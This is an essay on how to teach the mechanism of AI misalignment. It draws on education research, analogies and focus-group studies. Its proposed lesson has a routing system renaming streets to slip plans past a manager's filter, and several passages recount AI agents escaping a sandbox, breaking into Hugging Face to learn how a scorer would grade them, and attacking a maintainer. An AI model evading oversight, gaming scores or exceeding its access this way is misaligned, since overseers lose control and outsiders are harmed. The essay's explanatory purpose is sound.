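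### Why people don't notice the gap

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

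Participants rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots.

Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can probably retell the plot fairly well, and may mistake this for knowing how an AI system would come to attack people. But the plot goes from "it became intelligent" to "it decided to kill us" with very little in between. Someone who has learned to say that AI would be indifferent to us could make the same mistake. No known study has tried Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on AI risk, so both examples are guesses.

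Part of the illusion may come from the question's ambiguity. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean different things. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People may therefore rate their understanding highly because they know what a thing does or how to use it. A teacher who wants to expose the gap in their understanding should ask something narrower than "How could AI be dangerous?", such as "What would happen first, and what would that cause?"

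Showing people a gap in their understanding doesn't fill it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding, so people who become less sure of themselves have not necessarily found the flaw in their idea about AI. Even a good explanation can strengthen the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding just after hearing an explanation. This is a reason to ask questions during an explanation as well as after it.

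### A storybook about pilosas

Natural selection is probably the closest parallel to AI risk that researchers have tried to teach, because learners have to replace an explanation based on purpose with one based on an undirected process. For example, people often say that giraffes evolved long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. Long necks do help with that, but people wrongly imagine that need or effort changes an individual animal.

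Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, tried to teach the correct mechanism before this idea had hardened. Their first experiment involved 28 children aged five or six and 33 aged seven or eight, all from Boston. Each child heard a ten-page picture book about pilosas, invented mammals that eat insects. The book explains in six connected steps why pilosas once had trunks of many widths and now mostly have thin ones:

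1. Some pilosas have wide trunks and some have thin ones.
2. The weather changes abruptly, and the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels.
3. Pilosas with thin trunks can still reach the insects and stay healthy, while many with wide trunks go hungry and die.
4. The healthy pilosas have more young.
5. The young inherit their parents' kind of trunk.
6. Over the generations, thin trunks become the usual kind.

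The researchers kept every suggestion of purpose or intention out of the wording. In Boston University's *Can Young Children Understand Complex Science*, Kelemen complained that ordinary storybooks give animals human traits and leave out the explanation.

Before the story, each child answered ten questions about a different invented animal. Afterwards they answered similar questions about the pilosas, and then about another new animal. To count as understanding natural selection, a child had to know most of the relevant facts and explain unaided that animals with the useful trait survived better. A child who suggested at any point that an individual animal had acquired the trait during its life did not count. Forty-four of the children came back three months later for two more tests, one on another new animal.

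The table shows the percentage of children who met this standard. The last two rows come from a second experiment with 32 other children and a revised book.

| Children | Before | Pilosas, same day | New animal, same day | Pilosas, three months later | New animal, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 5–6, first book | 11 | 54 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Aged 7–8, first book | 42 | 90 | 79 | 87 | 87 |
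| Aged 5–6, revised book | 0 | 82 | 51 | No test | No test |
| Aged 7–8, revised book | 38 | 100 | 100 | No test | No test |

After only ten minutes of reading, the older children could apply the explanation to animals with different bodies and habitats, and they were still doing so three months later. The younger children found this harder. The change in their scores on the pilosa questions between the first day and three months later narrowly missed statistical significance, and only 21 of them took the later test.

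In the revised book, the change takes many generations. The book also says explicitly that an animal keeps the kind of trait it was born with, regardless of what it needs, which rules out the most common wrong mechanism. This may partly explain the higher scores, but the researchers also prompted the children more than before, with questions such as "What happened next?", and each age group had only 16 children.

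Neither experiment included a comparison group that answered the questions without hearing the story. This matters because the questions lead a child through the argument by asking, for example, which animals got more food and which had more babies. Kelemen and colleagues never told the children whether their answers were right, so the questions alone seem unlikely to have produced gains of this size. Still, the results show only the combined effect of the book and the questions.

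Later work moved closer to ordinary schools. Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016), in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, followed up the original study because it had taken place in a laboratory with a narrow range of families. *Teaching natural selection in early elementary classrooms* describes the first version taught by teachers, to second and third graders. Before the lessons, most of the children's purpose-based ideas, such as "they needed it", came with an explicit wrong mechanism, so they were more than loose wording. A teacher who hears that AI will come to hate us could ask how that would happen. The answer may reveal a second error, such as the belief that any sufficiently intelligent machine must develop human emotions.

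The same results may not hold for adults. Kelemen and colleagues chose young children because children's rival ideas are still fragmentary, and they note that older students improve only modestly even after long courses. In Asterhan and Resnick's study, university students learned almost nothing about evolution from an explanation without a refutation. Adults who already have a purpose-based explanation in mind may need to see it refuted before they read about the mechanism.

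### The greenhouse effect in 35 words

Adults have learned a mechanism from a short text in other cases, including one in which they knew little about it beforehand. Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. Eighty percent accepted that global warming was happening, but only 12 percent mentioned gases trapping heat when explaining how it works, and nobody correctly described the absorption of light. Even some environmental scientists and climate communicators were distressed to find that they could not explain the mechanism.

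The survey's results on the ozone confusion are also less encouraging than those of the follow-up by Reynolds and colleagues, who found in 2009 that people rarely named ozone depletion as a cause. In San Diego, 16 percent blamed destruction of the atmosphere, such as the loss of its ozone, in their own explanations, but 74 percent called ozone depletion a major cause when asked about it. Many people apparently still held the idea even though they no longer volunteered it.

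Ranney and Clark summarized the mechanism of global warming in 35 words. They explained that the Earth absorbs visible sunlight and emits the energy as infrared light, some of which greenhouse gases absorb on its way out. When people add more of these gases, energy leaves more slowly and the Earth warms. In three of their experiments, participants spent about two minutes reading a 400-word version.

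In the first of these, 126 undergraduates at two universities roughly doubled or tripled their scores on three key points. Their average score on the difference between light arriving and light leaving, for instance, rose from 20 to 56 percent. Two further experiments tested whether the learning lasted. Eighty students who read the text online went from 3.8 to 6.5 on a nine-point knowledge measure, and still scored 6.3 about four days later. A more varied online sample of 38 adults rose from 1.9 to 4.8, then fell to 3.9 after five or six days.

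The longest delay before a follow-up test was 34 days, in a study that gave 63 high-school students 45 minutes of lessons. All of them studied the mechanism, and half also estimated six surprising statistics about climate change before learning the true figures. The other half did the same with unrelated statistics. Three days later, both groups had gained about one point on a four-point scale. After 34 days, the students given relevant statistics kept a gain of 0.8 points, while the others kept only 0.3. This weakens the case for teaching the mechanism on its own, though the groups were small. It suggests that an explanation of misalignment should include some figures to help people remember it.

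Participants also became slightly more accepting of global warming. On a nine-point scale, the average rose from 6.2 to 6.5 among the online students and from 6.3 to 6.6 among the online adults. Most or all of the increase lasted until the delayed test. Conservatives changed about as much as liberals, but that comparison included only 38 adults and could have missed a moderate difference.

Increased acceptance is poor evidence that explaining the mechanism caused the change. In another experiment, acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8 among people who saw seven representative statistics with no explanation of the mechanism. Ranney and Clark then showed Berkeley students true but misleading statistics, and acceptance fell. People evidently change their minds in response to striking numbers even when the numbers are misleading or they don't understand the mechanism.

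The mechanism experiments mostly compared the same people before and after reading. Some included a group that skipped the first test, in case taking it revealed which answers the researchers wanted, but none included a group that read a different account of global warming. The experiments show that adults can learn a mechanism from 400 words, but not that this works better than another lesson of the same length.

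Ranney and Clark also argue that teaching mechanisms helps people judge a dispute. Anyone who says that greenhouse gases don't matter has to say which step in the explanation is wrong. Experts disagree more deeply about AI risk, so the steps won't settle the dispute, but learners can still use them to see where experts disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, mainly doubt that a system with a badly chosen objective would get enough power to do enormous damage.

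### Teaching the general pattern first

Chi's theory that learners put things in the wrong basic category suggests a different order of teaching. If students have no category for emergent processes, they should learn what such processes have in common before they study a particular one.

Xu (2015), in *Distinguishing Emergent and Sequential Processes by Learning Emergent Second-Order Features*, uses geese and aeroplanes in V formation to explain the five contrasts that Chi and her colleagues proposed. The geese all follow the same rule, and any goose may end up next to any other. They adjust simultaneously and independently, and they go on keeping their distance after the V breaks up. The pilots have different jobs and fly in set places. They act in order, depend on the leader's instructions, and stop coordinating once they land.

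Chi, Roscoe and colleagues tested this approach in 2012 with eighth and ninth graders. One group completed an online module on the general pattern of emergent processes, then read about how diffusion fits that pattern. The other group read a text about the nature of science instead of the module. Both groups read about diffusion and used a simulation of dye spreading through water. The students who had learned the general pattern gained more on a test of diffusion, and those who understood it best gained most.

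The result is promising but hard to interpret. The first group also received prompts to notice the simulation's emergent features, but the second group did not, so the prompts may have helped more than the general lesson did. And students who understand one difficult lesson well will usually do well on the next, whether or not the two are related.

Later results are weaker. In *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework*, VanBibber, Lai and colleagues (2020) taught 20 students with an updated version of the approach and 17 in the usual way. The first group did better on diffusion, but not on osmosis, natural selection or the formation of new species. Osmosis and the formation of species were the transfer topics, where the general pattern should have been most useful, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. In the two experiments reported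 in *Using Schema Training to Facilitate Students' Understanding*, engineering students also gained on some concepts but not on others.

Students may not need the general lesson. Grotzer, Derbiszewska and Solis interviewed fourth and sixth graders in 2017 and found that many could already reason this way about familiar things. When asked why children were sitting evenly spaced on a rug, one pupil suggested that the teacher had assigned the places, or that each child had picked a spot.

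Xu found that teaching people the features of emergent processes helped them sort new processes into the right category. But sorting is easier than explaining, and a learner who sorts a process correctly may still not know how it works.

### When the process does have a goal

To understand misalignment, learners have to drop the idea that the AI is hostile but keep the idea that it pursues a goal, which is more like revising their explanation than replacing it. A lesson on natural selection, by contrast, can remove purpose from the explanation altogether.

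This is a strong reason not to use Chi's training here. Students who learned that a misaligned AI system is an emergent process, like diffusion, would conclude that it has no goals, so they wouldn't expect it to look for a way around an obstacle, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The training might suit a different lesson, about harm that arises from many AI systems interacting without any one of them producing the overall pattern.

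Ranney and Clark's texts are a better model for length and for adult readers, but they explain the greenhouse effect, which involves no goals. Their participants filled a gap in their knowledge or replaced one physical explanation with another, and never had to decide what goal a physical process had.

The storybook design fits best. Its readers started with an explanation based on purpose, learned a chain of causes instead, and had to apply that chain to an animal they had never seen. The design needs two changes. The wording has to mention goals, because the system's goal is one of the causes. And adults probably hold their idea more firmly than five-year-olds do, so the lesson should begin by saying that the idea is wrong.

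The parallel with evolution is closer if we look at how an AI system gets its goal. Natural selection has no goal, yet it produced animals that search for food. Reinforcement learning has no goal either, but it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and this can produce a system that pursues something nobody intended. Unlike the pilosas' tunnels, the reward was chosen by people, who can change it. A teacher could use this comparison with learners who already understand natural selection, but for anyone else it would mean explaining one difficult idea with another.

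### A five-step explanation of misalignment

The following lesson is an untested proposal. It adapts the storybook's sequence for adults with no technical background and would take a few minutes to read. It begins by briefly refuting the idea that an AI system must hate people to harm them. The example is an imaginary system that plans routes for a delivery company. Each step ends with a question, followed by the answer in brackets.

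1. The system can choose among many plans. Every morning it compares thousands of routes for the company's vans. Some go past a school just as the children are leaving, and others keep to the ring road. A more capable system could find routes that nobody at the company had thought of. *Can you tell yet which plan it will use?* (No, because you don't know how it compares them.)

2. It uses the plan with the highest score. The system gets one point for every parcel delivered by six o'clock. The best plan that goes past the school delivers 900 parcels, and the best one that avoids it delivers 880. *Which does the system use?* (The one past the school, which scores 20 points more.)

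3. The score leaves out something people care about. The managers don't want to endanger children, but they took this for granted and never included it in the score. *How many points does the system lose if its plan endangers children?* (None.)

4. The system gives up what the score leaves out in order to get more of what it counts. It sends the vans past the school because that saves time, and it would do this without disliking children at all. *Tomorrow, roadworks will make the school road slower than the ring road. Which way will the system send the vans? Which way would a system that wanted to hurt children send them?* (This system will use the ring road. The other would still send them past the school.)

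5. The score stays the same when people interfere. A manager starts deleting any plan that goes past the school. If the system is able to rename streets in its plans, its best option may now be to give the school road a different name, so that the manager misses it. *Has the system turned against the manager?* (No. Deleted plans cost it parcels, and hiding the street avoids the loss.) *What could the company change?* (It could count the children's safety in the score, stop the system from renaming streets, and have someone check where the vans actually go.)

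The revised storybook added that animals keep the kind of trait they were born with, which ruled out the idea that animals change because they need to. The fifth step corresponds to that addition and is meant to rule out the idea that a machine starts out indifferent and becomes vengeful when somebody tries to stop it.

Learners should try to answer each question before they see the answer. In Xu's experiment, people who tried to work out the features of emergent processes and then read the correct ones did better than people who tried and got no feedback. Teaching the features first and then asking for an explanation worked equally well, so the order probably matters less than having learners attempt an answer and find out whether it was right.

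A teacher who is present should also ask what learners mean by their answers. One child tested by Kelemen and colleagues said that some animals had "evolved" longer legs. This sounded promising, but when the experimenter asked what "evolved" meant, the child answered "turn into". Similarly, an adult who says that the routing system "went rogue" may or may not understand the causal mechanism.

The storybook researchers' strict scoring would need adjusting. They could treat any hint that an animal had changed to meet a need as a misconception, but for the routing system, "it wanted to deliver more parcels" is a correct answer, while "it wanted to get back at the manager" is a misconception. "It didn't care about the children" could mean either that the children were missing from the score or that the system was callous, so it needs a follow-up question.

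As a transfer test, learners could predict what a hospital scheduler would do if it scored points only for short waiting times. If patients without a booking don't count as waiting, a good answer might be that it would fill the day with quick appointments and never book patients who need long ones. The case looks quite different from the vans, as the new animals did from the pilosas, and learners who had only memorised the story about the school would struggle with it.

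The routing system in the lesson is simpler than many real systems. It compares scores while it is working, whereas a chatbot or coding agent may only have picked up habits that scored well in training. For such a system, the second step should say that training strengthened whatever behaviour earned points. The routing system also gives the children no weight, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have given outsiders some. A further question could cover this by supposing that the managers take ten points off any plan that goes past the school. The children now count for something, but the vans still go past the school because that plan scores 890 and the alternative scores 880.

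## Analogies, stories and real incidents as teaching examples

The routing system is new to everyone, so the lesson has to explain all of it. Many people who write about AI risk prefer to compare AI to something familiar, such as King Midas or a genie, or to tell the story of a real incident. This saves time, but learners can draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison. Most of the research on when this happens concerns physics, puzzles and business negotiation, so applying it to AI is an inference.

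### Relations and surface features

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that people who understand an analogy carry over the relations between things but not their attributes. For example, people who compare sound to waves on water may infer that sound weakens with distance and rebounds off large obstacles, but not that it is wet. Gentner also proposed that people favour relations that form a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over isolated ones.

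The river in the water controller example corresponds to the schoolchildren in the routing example because each is missing from a score, though the two have almost nothing else in common. A learner who sees the correspondence can work out that adding what is missing might help in both cases.

Learners go wrong when they carry over attributes instead. Clement's *Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change* (2013) describes a study of science classes in which many students came to think that atoms are alive and divide like cells. The researchers blamed the analogies used in the lessons.

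Even a good analogy doesn't help people who don't notice that it applies. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes a well-known experiment in which students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10 percent of students thought of this unaided. Others first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. Roughly another 30 percent of these students found the answer, and 30 percent more did so after a hint that the story might help.

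People tend to think of examples that look similar to the situation at hand. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which people had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a situation that had the same structure as a scene in a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also looked like it, compared with only 30 percent when it didn't.

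A report of a computer system evading its operators resembles *The Terminator*, but the causes may be closer to those in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. People will probably think of the film by themselves but need help to think of the broom story, which makes misalignment harder to explain.

### From a spring to a table

Learners sometimes reject a sound analogy. Many physics students think a table cannot push up on a book, because the table is merely in the way. They agree that a compressed spring pushes back against a hand, but may deny that the table is anything like the spring. *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions* (Clement, 1993) reports on lessons that address this by adding intermediate cases. The lesson begins with the hand on the spring, which Clement calls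 the anchor, then moves to a book on a foam pad, a book on a thin, flexible board, and finally the book on the table. The teacher spends about 25 minutes asking questions about each case.

Stephens and Clement (2008) report in *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge* that students' average scores rose from about 25 to 79 percent in the unit that included this lesson. That was a gain of 54.5 points, compared with 28.2 for a control group. In a unit on Newton's third law, the corresponding gains were 44.2 and 14.5 points.

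These differences are large, but they can't all be credited to the analogies, because the teacher also bounced a beam of light off a mirror on a desk. The spot on the wall moved down when somebody stood on the desk, which let students see that the desk bent. Clement reports that some students changed their minds at each stage of the lesson. He also describes a cleaner comparison, in which students read either the chain of bridging cases or a passage of the same length with many separate examples of Newton's third law. Those who read the bridging cases learned more, although only 14 students took part.

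Experts were poor judges of what students would find obvious. Clement and his colleagues expected students to accept that a brick wall exerts a force on a fist that hits it, but only 40 percent did, compared with 93 percent for the spring. Writers on AI risk may be making the same mistake, since they mostly choose comparisons that seem apt to them.

A bridging lesson on AI could start with a satnav that sends heavy traffic through a village because this saves each driver two minutes. Most people would presumably agree that the satnav has no grudge against the village. The next case could be the routing system that renames a street to get its plans past the manager, and the last could be the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Each step adds some capability and some resistance to interference, while the reason for the harm stays much the same. Nobody has tried this sequence, and the satnav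 may not work as a starting example.

### Two cases side by side

Learners usually do better with two examples than with one, provided they compare them. In *Learning and Transfer* (2003), Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson taught negotiation to novices through case studies, and those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. In *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (2013), Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn pooled 57 experiments and found that comparison generally led to more learning than studying a single case or several cases one after another. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people apply a relation to a new case.

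Clement cites a study in which several analogies worked better than one only when they covered different aspects of the subject. According to Gray and Holyoak, simply telling learners to compare two cases doesn't reliably direct them to what matters. A teacher should ask what the cases have in common, explain which parts correspond, and say where the analogy breaks down.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell describes the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas as versions of one old story about getting what you asked for instead of what you wanted. If he is right, a teacher gains little by telling all three.

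### Seven common comparisons

The table shows what each comparison suggests about an AI system. The last column is guesswork based on the stories, since no researchers are known to have asked learners what they take from these stories.

| Comparison | Goal | Competence | Regard for people | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas's wish | Turn whatever he touches to gold | Unlimited, but with no planning | None | Only greedy people are at risk. |
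| Sorcerer's apprentice | Fill a cauldron with water | Tireless, but with no idea when to stop | None | An expert will step in and stop it. |
| Genie | Grant the wish as worded | Almost unlimited | Often resentful | AI will twist our words out of spite. |
| Paperclip maximiser | Make as many paperclips as possible | Superhuman | None | A clever machine would see that its goal is silly. |
| Ants on a building site | Finish the building | Far beyond the ants' | Little or none, with people as the ants | AI will look down on us. |
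| Profit-seeking company | Make a profit | High, including planning | Some, because of staff, customers and the law | Greedy executives are to blame. |
| Virus | None, though natural selection favours spreading | Good at spreading, but unable to plan | None | AI has no goal, so it won't look for a way round obstacles. |

Midas asks for the golden touch and then finds that he can't eat. He had taken food for granted, just as the delivery company's managers took the children's safety for granted. But people usually tell the story as a warning against greed, so a learner could conclude that an AI system built by a charity would be safe. The story also doesn't explain why a system would seek resources or avoid shutdown, because the golden touch doesn't pursue anything.

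Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*. In the 1940 Disney film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares pointed out that the broom "fulfills the task it was given all too well" rather than rebelling. He added that flooding the room is a good way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full.

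This is probably the best of the seven for correcting the malice account, because it shows a machine-like helper doing harm with no motive except its task. It has two weaknesses. When Mickey chops up the broom, the splinters become new brooms that keep working, and a viewer could easily see that as defiance. The broom also has exactly the goal Mickey gave it, whereas Soares thinks the more important problem is that nobody knows how to give a very capable system a chosen goal. He illustrates this with natural selection, which rewarded only passing on genes yet produced people who use birth control. That comparison would pair better with the broom than Midas would, because it covers a different aspect of misalignment.

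The genie is the riskiest choice. In some versions the genie just follows instructions, but in others it is a prisoner that resents its master and looks for wording it can exploit. A learner who remembers the second kind has learned the malice account of AI risk. They may also think that wording the wish more carefully would solve the problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this will not always work.

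The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a superintelligence and give it the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that a target of a million paperclips might not solve the problem, because the system could never be completely certain that it had made enough and might go on making more.

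The paperclip story explains why a system would try to get resources that people need, even though its goal clearly involves no hatred of them. It sounds silly, so listeners may reply that nobody would build such a system, or that one so clever would know better. The second reply is a misconception, which the water controller example can help to correct. The story also assumes that the system has almost unlimited power, and experts disagree about that. A teacher should say that the story illustrates a mechanism and isn't a forecast.

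Hawking used a version of the ant comparison in the same answer as his line about malice and competence. He described someone who has nothing against ants but runs a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. Most people have harmed ants without hating them, so they know from experience that harm doesn't require hatred. But unlike the ants, people choose what to build and can still correct it. Someone who hears only that we would be like ants may conclude that any very capable AI must be dangerous, or that it would despise us.

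Companies make a good analogy because they are real, pursue a measurable goal, plan ahead, and sometimes evade rules that get in the way. But a company is made of people, and listeners will tend to imagine someone like the chairman in Knobe's study, who most people say did harm on purpose. The analogy would therefore give listeners who already blame AI's harms on bad actors no reason to change their minds.

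Comparing AI to a virus has the opposite problem. The comparison avoids suggesting malice, because nobody thinks that flu hates its victims, but it also leaves out the idea that an AI can pursue a goal. "Virus" may also remind people of computer viruses, which are written on purpose.

### What metaphors do to policy

Comparisons can also affect what people want done about AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and argues that metaphors influence policy at five points: what inventors build, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. For instance, an American court might shield chatbot makers from liability for false statements if it likened chatbots to search engines, but might not if it saw chatbots as producing their own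 content.

Several of the 55 analogies imply different causes of harm. Describing AI as an "optimization process" draws attention to badly chosen targets and discourages people from assuming that it behaves like a person, while describing it as a tool for malicious actors draws attention to criminals and terrorists. A government that thought of AI only as such a tool might focus on who has access to it and neglect what the systems actually optimize for.

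LawAI supports its case mainly with legal and historical examples. These show that people used a metaphor in their arguments, but seldom that a different metaphor would have changed the outcome. LawAI also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended more policing and punishment than people who read about a "virus", though a majority favoured law and order even in the virus group. No known experiment has compared metaphors for AI risk.

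A metaphor used in teaching can be wrong, because it leads learners to make predictions that a teacher can check. A learner who takes the genie seriously, for example, will expect an AI system to do harm even when this gains it nothing. LawAI also suggests that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, which may be a sensible attitude for lawyers but is too lenient for teaching.

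Grouping metaphors by how dramatic they are can hide this difference. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) sorts metaphors for AI from purely mechanical to mythical, and puts the Terminator, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice in the same top category. It argues that these metaphors highlight loss of control and hide the ordinary engineering and human effort behind AI. That criticism is fair to all three, even though the Terminator hunts people down while the apprentice's broom only carries water.

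### Telling focus groups about Hugging Face

A real incident, unlike a fable, can persuade people that the danger isn't imaginary. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting to a message as they listen to it.

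In the first round, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future risks no longer seemed like scaremongering.

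Participants in the second round also brought up films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *Star Trek*. The research on recalling films would predict this, but, as Engagious acknowledges, the script had encouraged it by mentioning "science fiction" and "Hollywood". We therefore can't tell from these groups how many people would have thought of the films unprompted.

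The tests are weak evidence in other ways too. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other arguments between the rounds, so the story about Hugging Face may not be the only reason for the better response. Most importantly, the firm was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. It measured whether people found the script persuasive, but doesn't report how they explained the agents' decision to break in.

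The list of films doesn't show that either, because their plots differ. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and kitchen appliances simply start killing people. In *2001*, the ship's computer turns on the crew after learning they plan to disconnect it, and defends its actions by saying the mission is too important. A participant who mentioned *2001* may have understood instrumental convergence rather well, while one who mentioned *Maximum Overdrive* probably had something else in mind. The moderator could have found out by asking what the machine in the film was trying to do.

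### When an incident teaches the mechanism

Engagious sums up its story as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. This is accurate, but a film villain could do the same things, and the summary leaves out what the agents were trying to achieve. Listeners who aren't given a motive will probably supply one from a film they know.

An account of the same incident could begin with the agents' goal. They broke into a company largely to find out how an automated scorer would judge their exercises. This version shows learners the relation they need to understand, that a system may do harm because the harm seems to help with its task. It is also harder to confuse with the plot of *The Terminator*, because Skynet isn't trying to get a good score.

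An incident is most useful for teaching when investigators have good evidence of what the system was pursuing and the storyteller includes that evidence. Incidents in which the system targets a particular person are harder to use. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer was apparently trying to get its code accepted, but a newcomer will see spite, and a few sentences may not persuade them otherwise. A chatbot's hostile outburst is an even worse first example, because the model's own words supply a motive and there is no clear task to point to instead.

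Fables and real incidents have complementary strengths, so a teacher could compare one of each, such as Mickey's broom and the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, and the agents attacked a company when they already had an answer that would have earned full marks. The teacher could ask what each was trying to achieve, why it didn't stop when it had done enough, and who would have had to notice. The teacher should also explain where the comparison breaks down: unlike the broom, the agents sometimes wrote that what they were doing might be wrong.

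Raising *The Terminator* deliberately may also work better than hoping nobody thinks of it. Learners could say what Skynet would have done with the power to delete Hugging Face's machines, then hear that the agent which gained this power left the machines alone.

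## Judging a lesson by understanding rather than by worry or reassurance

Engagious found that the story of the Hugging Face break-in made people take AI risk more seriously, but it didn't report what they thought the agents were trying to do. Many studies of messages about AI have the same gap. Researchers measure how worried, persuaded or reassured people are, and all of these can change without people understanding the cause of the harm any better.

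Suppose three people read the lesson about the delivery company's routing system. One used to be terrified of Skynet and is now calmer, because she has learned that the company can change what earns points and check where the vans go. Another saw no reason to worry, since machines have no feelings, and is now uneasy. The third used to fear angry robots, now fears badly scored ones, and still rates his worry at seven out of ten. All three have learned the same thing, but their worry ratings would show a fall, a rise and no change.

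### Calmer after a definition

The FrameWorks Institute began testing ways to explain AI with a pilot survey of 250 people. Participants defined AI in their own words, and some described it as sentient and autonomous. They then rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", read one of five short definitions and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. One added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

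Ratings improved on average after people read a definition, and 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. Neither result is strong evidence of learning. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from just answering the same questions twice. The 21 percent figure is based on people's own opinion of their understanding, which can be inaccurate. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared what 288 trainee and serving teachers in Taiwan said about their knowledge of AI with their results on a multiple-choice test. The two were only weakly related, and some groups of teachers overestimated their knowledge while others underestimated it.

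After the pilot, the institute ran three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults from July 2022 to March 2023. It also held six focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. In the surveys, people either read a short message or went straight to the questions. Compared with no message, two messages about the people who design and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4 percent and the other by about 6 percent. The published graphs of the survey results don't cover belief in AI consciousness or fear of a takeover.

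The evidence that a definition calmed people comes from the focus groups and interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The FrameWorks Institute reports that they were "seemingly reassured" when they read that AI is not conscious, but doesn't say how many. In the August 2024 interviews, the sentence about consciousness always opened a longer text about corporate power or social bias, so something else in the text may have reassured them.

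The institute reasonably counts this as a success. It wants people to see that humans design AI and can regulate it. Someone who thinks of AI as an unstoppable force has little reason to care about the rules for its use in hospitals or police stations, and the focus groups moved on from existential threats to preventing harm. It also makes sense for a person who fears a takeover only because she thinks AI is conscious to be less afraid once she stops thinking so. The institute acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical detail and could make AI seem more objective than it is.

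On the indifference account, though, these participants may have picked up a new error. They used to think AI could take over because it was conscious, and now they think it can't because it isn't. Both conclusions assume that a machine needs a mind like ours to do serious harm, but the water controller does its damage without being aware of anything. The definition didn't correct this assumption, which now reassures the participants instead of worrying them.

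Since the forecast is contested, the reason someone is calm matters. A person who expects engineers to test and supervise powerful systems holds a view that many experts share, but one who is calm because "it's only a computer process" has misunderstood how the harm could happen. The institute could have told these people apart by asking what had reassured them. Its explanation, that the statement about consciousness eased their fears, suggests that at least some had the mistaken reason. The result may therefore be a success for a campaign about bias in public services, but it isn't evidence that people came to understand AI risk better.

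The age of the research matters too. The last survey wave ended four months after ChatGPT's release, when "identifying patterns in data" was a fair description of most of the AI that people had come across. The FrameWorks Institute still recommends much the same definition. Its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) tells communicators not to describe AI "as if it has its own intentions, motivations, or agency". The toolkit is right that people make the important decisions, but a journalist who followed this advice strictly would struggle to explain what the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do.

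### Which message wins, and what headlines change

Campaigners measure reactions to find out what will make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

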